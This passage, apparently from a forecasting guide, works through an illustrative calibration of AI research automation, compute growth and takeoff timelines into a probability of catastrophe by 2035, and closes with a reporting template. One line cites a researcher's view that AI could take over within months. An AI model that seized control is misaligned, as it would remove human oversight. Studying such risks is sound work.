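| Repeated assessments of Anthropic | no rise in the progress multiplier over a year | less weight on the accelerated path |
| AI's effect on the whole AI research process | at least three times as fast | accelerated path becomes the main case |
| Growth of a leading developer's compute | below 2.5-fold for a year | more weight on the compute-slowdown variant |
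| Cyber test with active human defenders | AI succeeds in most runs | higher cyber curve, same general weights |
| Laboratory trials with novices | newer models help no more than older ones on tasks that leave room for improvement | flatter biology curve |
| Open-weight models' lag in cyber skills | below 3 months | higher chance of misuse, same capability curve |
| Binding limits on training | the United States and China both accept them | more weight on the pause branch |

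The threefold speed-up comes from the Centre for Future Generations, which uses it to define automated AI research. When a trigger relies on test scores, the modeller should wait for a second result from different tests, because a new set of tasks can change a trend by itself. The table needs triggers for lowering the weight on acceleration as well as raising it, since someone who looks only for signs of acceleration would have no reason to lower it.

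## A worked calibration to 2035

This example estimates the probability of catastrophe by the end of 2035, starting from a guess about how much of AI research is automated. It measures capability by the labour multiplier, 1/(1 − f), where f is the share of AI research tasks that AI can do. "2 to 5 times human level" therefore means that AI can do 50% to 80% of those tasks. Every input is illustrative, including those close to published estimates.

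| Input | Illustrative value | Nearest published figure |
|---|---|---|
| f in January 2026 | 1/3 | 0.25 to 0.5 (Kwa) |
| Rise in the log of effective compute that raises the log-odds of f by 1 | 2.8 | 1.5 to 4.2 (Kwa) |
| Growth of effective compute per year | 4.5-fold, 13-fold or 65-fold | 13-fold (Kwa) |
| Danger threshold | labour multiplier of 5 | none |
| Hazard above the threshold | 1% a year | none |
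| Weights of the three paths | 30%, 50% and 20% | 10% to 40% for acceleration |

The first two rows use the automation equation from Kwa's research model. The 65-fold path doubles his pace of software progress, so efficiency grows 25-fold a year instead of fivefold, while computing power still grows 2.6-fold (25 × 2.6 = 65). The 4.5-fold path is a slow case in which efficiency grows about 1.7-fold a year.

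### From automation to dates

The odds of f, f/(1 − f), always equal the labour multiplier minus one, which makes the arithmetic short.

1. Convert the levels to odds. At f = 1/3 the multiplier is 1.5 and the odds are 0.5. A multiplier of 2 means odds of 1, and a multiplier of 5 means odds of 4.
2. Find the rise in log-odds. Reaching level 2 takes ln(1/0.5) = 0.69, and reaching level 5 takes ln(4/0.5) = 2.08.
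3. Multiply by 2.8. The log of effective compute has to rise by 1.94 for level 2 and 5.82 for level 5, so effective compute has to grow about 7-fold and 340-fold.
4. Divide by the log of yearly growth, which gives the time in years.

In one line:

years = 2.8 × ln((level − 1) / 0.5) / ln(yearly growth)

| | 4.5-fold a year | 13-fold a year | 65-fold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log of yearly growth | 1.50 | 2.56 | 4.17 |
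| Years to level 2 | 1.29 | 0.76 | 0.46 |
| Date of level 2 | April 2027 | October 2026 | June 2026 |
| Years to level 5 | 3.87 | 2.27 | 1.39 |
| Date of level 5 | November 2029 | April 2028 | May 2027 |

The 65-fold path is a crude model of acceleration because its growth rate jumps once, in January 2026, instead of rising as AI improves. If growth stays at 13-fold until AI reaches level 2 in October 2026 and then jumps to 65-fold, AI reaches level 5 in September 2027, about three and a half months later than in the table.

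Constant growth is also a simplification on the other two paths. In the fuller calculation worked through earlier, where growth responds to automation and to slower spending on chips, f reaches 89% in January 2029, the same as on the 13-fold path. But f reaches 99% in October 2031 on the 13-fold path and in early 2033 in the fuller calculation. The constant-growth shortcut is therefore good enough for level 5 but too fast for levels near full automation.

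### What late 2026 says about the inputs

By October 2026 the three paths have labour multipliers of about 1.75, 2.0 and 2.5. Kwa suggests asking laboratory employees about their productivity as one way to estimate f, and two companies have published answers.

OpenAI asked its researchers what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months. The median answers were 40% of their team's headcount or, in a separate question, 30% of its computing power. If 60 people with agents are worth 100 without them, the labour multiplier is 100/60, or 1.7. In the research model, with the exponents used earlier (0.25 for labour and 0.65 for compute), losing 30% of compute lowers research output to 79% of its previous level, and offsetting that loss takes a labour multiplier of 2.5.

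The Decoder reports that 130 Anthropic employees gave a median estimate in March 2026 that Mythos Preview raised their output fourfold. Anthropic thinks the true figure is somewhat lower. The October polls described earlier gave an average of 12.

| Evidence | Implied labour multiplier | Implied f |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents complete 35% to 46% of delegated tasks of two to eight hours | 1.5 to 1.9 | 35% to 46% |
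| OpenAI's researchers would trade 40% of headcount | 1.7 | 40% |
| OpenAI's researchers would trade 30% of compute | 2.5 | 60% |
| Anthropic's staff, March | 4 | 75% |
| Anthropic's staff, October | 12 | 92% |

OpenAI's answers cover almost exactly the range from 1.75 to 2.5, so they support the starting value of 1/3 but don't show which of the three paths is right. The answers are also unreliable, because the sample was 101 people, according to iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), and someone who has just reorganised their work around agents may fear a three-month loss of access more than the long-run loss would justify.

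Anthropic's answers cast doubt on the starting value. Tracing a multiplier of 4 in mid-March back at 13-fold growth puts f at about 71% in January, far above the top of Kwa's range. The January value falls inside that range only if the true March multiplier was at most about 2.2, a little over half of what the staff reported. If the staff were right, Anthropic reached level 5 in July 2026, 21 months before the date in the table.

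The value of 2.8 also looks doubtful for Anthropic. Between March and October, the multiplier minus one rose from 3 to 11, or by 1.3 in log-odds. Matching that rise would require a value of 1.2 if effective compute grew 13-fold a year, or 1.9 if it grew 65-fold. But the March figure is a median and the October figure is an average, so part of the rise may come from that difference.

The growth rates can be checked against capability scores. METR's estimate of the yearly gain in Anthropic's index rose from about 15 points to about 29 around October 2025, according to 凤凰网. If each doubling of effective compute adds the same number of points, the faster rate corresponds to effective compute growing about 140-fold a year instead of 13-fold. OpenAI's results show a much smaller increase. iXBT reports that progress on the company's own version of the index has been 16.4 points a year since August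 2025, compared with Epoch AI's figure of 14 since late 2024. The 16.4-point rate corresponds to about 20-fold growth a year. The 65-fold path lies between the two companies' rates.

Even where growth has sped up, AI may not be the reason. Naam cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of Anthropic's acceleration. If so, effective compute would still be growing quickly, but a modeller would have less reason to expect further speed-ups as f rises.

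The 4.5-fold path describes the present least accurately. It would mean the best scores were rising only about 8 points a year, and neither Epoch AI nor the two companies report growth that slow. It is still useful as a case in which growth drops sharply from 2027.

Some forecasts are faster than all three paths. TheZvi quotes Benjamin Todd, who extrapolated Anthropic's internal data and found near-full automation plausible by the end of 2027. At that date, f is 76% on the 13-fold path and 91% on the 65-fold path. Lifland and colleagues think AI will probably be able to replace all human researchers during 2027. To express that view in this model, they would also have to raise the starting value or lower the 2.8.

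### The same exercise on the gap scale

On the gap scale, the median professional scores 0, the best human 1 and superintelligence 3. The labour multiplier doesn't convert into a gap score, so the example assumes, for illustration, that the Automated Coder arrives at a labour multiplier of 5 and has a gap score of 1. On the 13-fold path, it arrives in April 2028, a month earlier than the forecast Kokotajlo's preferred method produced in August 2026. The score of 1 is generous because the milestone concerns only coding.

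The next step uses probabilities that Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project published in December 2025. He gave a 30% chance that superintelligence would follow the Automated Coder within a year and a 60% chance that it would follow within three years. The project's model, run with his parameters, gave 26% and 43%. He raised the chances partly because the model leaves out AI's effect on chip design, chip production and the wider economy. He also expects companies with vast amounts of AI labour to move towards research that needs fewer experiments.

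A takeoff from a score of 1 to a score of 3 covers two gaps. If the score rises evenly, a one-year takeoff covers one gap every six months, so AI reaches a score of 2 after six months and a score of 5 after two years. A three-year takeoff takes three times as long to reach each score. The table gives the dates for both takeoffs, with the one-year case first.

| Path | Labour multiplier of 2 | Gap score of 2 | Labour multiplier of 5 | Gap score of 5 |
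|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.5-fold | April 2027 | May 2030 or May 2031 | November 2029 | November 2031 or November 2035 |
| 13-fold | October 2026 | October 2028 or October 2029 | April 2028 | April 2030 or April 2034 |
| 65-fold | June 2026 | November 2027 or November 2028 | May 2027 | May 2029 or May 2033 |

The slowest and fastest curves reach "2 times human level" 10 months apart, while changing the unit on the 13-fold path moves the date by two or three years. The curves reach "5 times" 30 months apart, and changing the unit moves that date by either two or six years. Lifland also gives a 40% chance that superintelligence takes more than three years, in which case the score of 5 could come long after 2035.

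A third unit would instead move the date earlier. According to iXBT, OpenAI's agents now do 5.7 eight-hour days of work per researcher every day, up from 0.5. If "5 times human level" refers to the number of workers, OpenAI passed it in 2026. But the agents are not equivalent to five extra researchers, because OpenAI's specialists told the company that people still supplied most of the key ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra.

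*AI 2027*, in which AI goes from full coding automation to superintelligence during 2027, offers a rough check on the length of takeoff. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) calculate that the same takeoff would run from late 2027 to mid-2029 if the world kept to 65% of the scenario's pace, their estimate in February. That is about a year and a half, near the short end of the range in the table. They expected slower growth in compute and staff to lengthen the takeoff, although their later estimate of the pace was higher.

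The calibration also simplifies by using the same takeoff chances on all three paths. In the AI Futures Project's model, early automation tends to go with fast takeoff, because the parameters that speed up one also speed up the other. Kokotajlo isn't sure this is right. He argues that if automation comes late, so much computing power will have piled up that takeoff could be extremely fast.

### Probability of catastrophe by 2035

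The hazard of 1% a year begins on the day AI reaches level 5. A path that crosses with t years left before the end of 2035 has a probability of 1 − 0.99^t. With the labour multiplier as the unit, the results are:

| Path | Illustrative weight | Years above level 5 | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.5-fold | 30% | 6.1 | 6.0% |
| 13-fold | 50% | 7.7 | 7.5% |
| 65-fold | 20% | 8.6 | 8.3% |
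| Mixture | 100% | | 7.2% |

The mixture is 0.3 × 6.0% + 0.5 × 7.5% + 0.2 × 8.3%, or about 7.2%. Any choice of weights would give a total between 6.0% and 8.3%. Keeping the other two weights in the same proportion, the total is 7.0% if the 65-fold path gets 10% instead of 20%, and 7.5% if it gets 40%.

The large differences in effective compute growth have little effect on the result because all three paths cross the threshold well before 2035, and even the slowest has more than six years of exposure. Raising the threshold shortens that exposure, and the slowest path is the first to have none.

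| Threshold (share of tasks automated) | 4.5-fold | 13-fold | 65-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 (80%) | 6.0% | 7.5% | 8.3% |
| 20 (95%) | 3.2% | 5.9% | 7.3% |
| 100 (99%) | 0.2% | 4.2% | 6.3% |
| 200 (99.5%) | 0% | 3.4% | 5.8% |

At a threshold of 200, the 4.5-fold path doesn't cross until 2037, so it adds no risk by 2035 and the weights matter much more. Moving the 65-fold path's weight from 10% to 40% raises the total from 2.5% to 3.6%, a relative increase of more than 40%, compared with about 6% at a threshold of 5. Because growth will probably slow in the 2030s, the lower rows overstate the risk on the first two paths.

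The gap scale has the same effect as a higher threshold. Suppose the hazard starts at a gap score of 5, and treat Lifland's chances as 30% each for a one-year and a three-year takeoff, and 40% that AI doesn't reach the score before 2036. On the 13-fold path, the one-year takeoff leaves 5.7 years of exposure and a 5.6% risk, and the three-year takeoff leaves 1.7 years and a 1.7% risk. The total risk is 0.3 × 5.6% + 0.3 × 1.7%, or 2.2%. The 4.5-fold path gives 1.3%, the 65-fold path 2.7%, and the mixture gives 2.0%.

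Those figures are a little low, because a takeoff that lasts "less than a year" may last only four months, and one that takes more than three years could still end before 2036. A lognormal distribution that matches both of Lifland's probabilities gives 2.2%, 3.2% and 3.8% for the three paths and 3.0% for the mixture. Either way, "5" means a risk of about 7% with one unit and 2% to 3% with the other.

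### Which inputs matter most

The table varies one input at a time and keeps the others at their illustrative values. Every row except the last uses the 13-fold path, where the starting result is 7.5%.

| Rank | Input | Low-risk and high-risk values | Date of crossing | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yearly hazard | 0.5% and 2% | April 2028 in both cases | 3.8% to 14.5% |
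| 2 | Unit of "5" | gap score and labour multiplier | 2030 or later, and April 2028 | 2.2% to 7.5% |
| 3 | Threshold | 20 and 2 | December 2029 and October 2026 | 5.9% to 8.9% |
| 4 | Growth of effective compute | 4.5-fold and 65-fold | November 2029 and May 2027 | 6.0% to 8.3% |
| 5 | Rise in log effective compute per unit of log-odds | 4.2 and 1.5 | May 2029 and March 2027 | 6.4% to 8.4% |
| 6 | f in January 2026 | 0.25 and 0.5 | September 2028 and July 2027 | 7.1% to 8.2% |
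| 7 | Weight of the 65-fold path | 10% and 40% | not applicable | 7.0% to 7.5% (mixture) |

The hazard comes first even though its range is the narrowest in the table. People who study the subject disagree by far more than a factor of two in either direction. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, thinks AI could take over within 6 to 12 months, as thezvi reported in November 2026. A hazard of 1% a year that begins in 2028 can't represent his view at any growth rate.

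The probability is less sensitive to the starting value of f than to most other inputs, so the conflict between OpenAI's and Anthropic's surveys has little effect on it. If Anthropic's staff were right in March and AI reached level 5 in July 2026, the probability rises from 7.5% to 9.1%. The conflict is serious for a model used to forecast 2028, because in the middle of that year AI does about 83% of research tasks if f started at 1/3, and about 96% if the staff were right.

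Changing one input at a time also misses the effect of changing several together. If f starts at 0.25, the rise per unit of log-odds is 4.2 and effective compute grows 4.5-fold a year, AI doesn't reach level 5 until December 2032 and the probability is 3.0%. With all three inputs at their opposite extremes, AI reaches level 5 in mid-2026 and the probability is 9.1%. That range is more than twice as wide as any of the three inputs produces alone. The combinations aren't equally likely, because a company whose AI speeds up research a lot would probably have both a high f and fast growth.

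The ranking depends on the threshold. At a labour multiplier of 200, growth of effective compute moves the probability from zero to 5.8% and ranks above the choice between the two units of "5", which no longer applies. A modeller should therefore recalculate the table whenever the threshold changes.

### A template for reporting a calibration

The right-hand column of the one-page template gives the values from the example. A reader who disagrees with an entry should be able to recalculate everything below it.

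| Item | What to state | Worked example (all inputs illustrative) |
|---|---|---|
| Harm | the event, its size and the end date | an unspecified catastrophe by 31 December 2035 |
| Unit | the quantity, the field and the comparison group | labour multiplier in AI research, compared with the same team without AI |
| Threshold | the level and why it is dangerous | 5; no justification, so not usable for a real estimate |
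| Starting level | value, date and range | f = 1/3 in January 2026; 0.25 to 0.5 |
| Link from inputs to capability | the equation and its constants | log-odds of f rise by the log of effective-compute growth divided by 2.8 |
| Growth paths | rate on each path, and when it changes | 4.5-fold, 13-fold and 65-fold a year, constant |
| Real-work correction | gap between test tasks and real work, or why none is needed | none, because f already refers to real research tasks |
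| Crossing dates | one for each path, including "not before the end date" | November 2029, April 2028, May 2027 |
| Weights | one for each path, and the evidence already used to set them | 30%, 50%, 20% |
| Hazard | yearly rate, when it starts and which safeguards it assumes | 1% from the crossing date; safeguards never improve |
| Result | each path first, then the mixture | 6.0%, 7.5%, 8.3%; mixture 7.2% |
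| Result in a second unit | the same number on another scale | gap score of 5: mixture 2% to 3% |
| Checks | recent measurements that fit, and those that don't | OpenAI's surveys fit; Anthropic's imply a higher f; 4.5-fold is too slow for 2026 |
| Sensitivity | inputs in order of effect, with ranges | hazard, unit, threshold, growth, automation speed, starting f, weights |
| Revision | date of the next update and what would trigger an earlier one | every six months, or after a new outside assessment of f |
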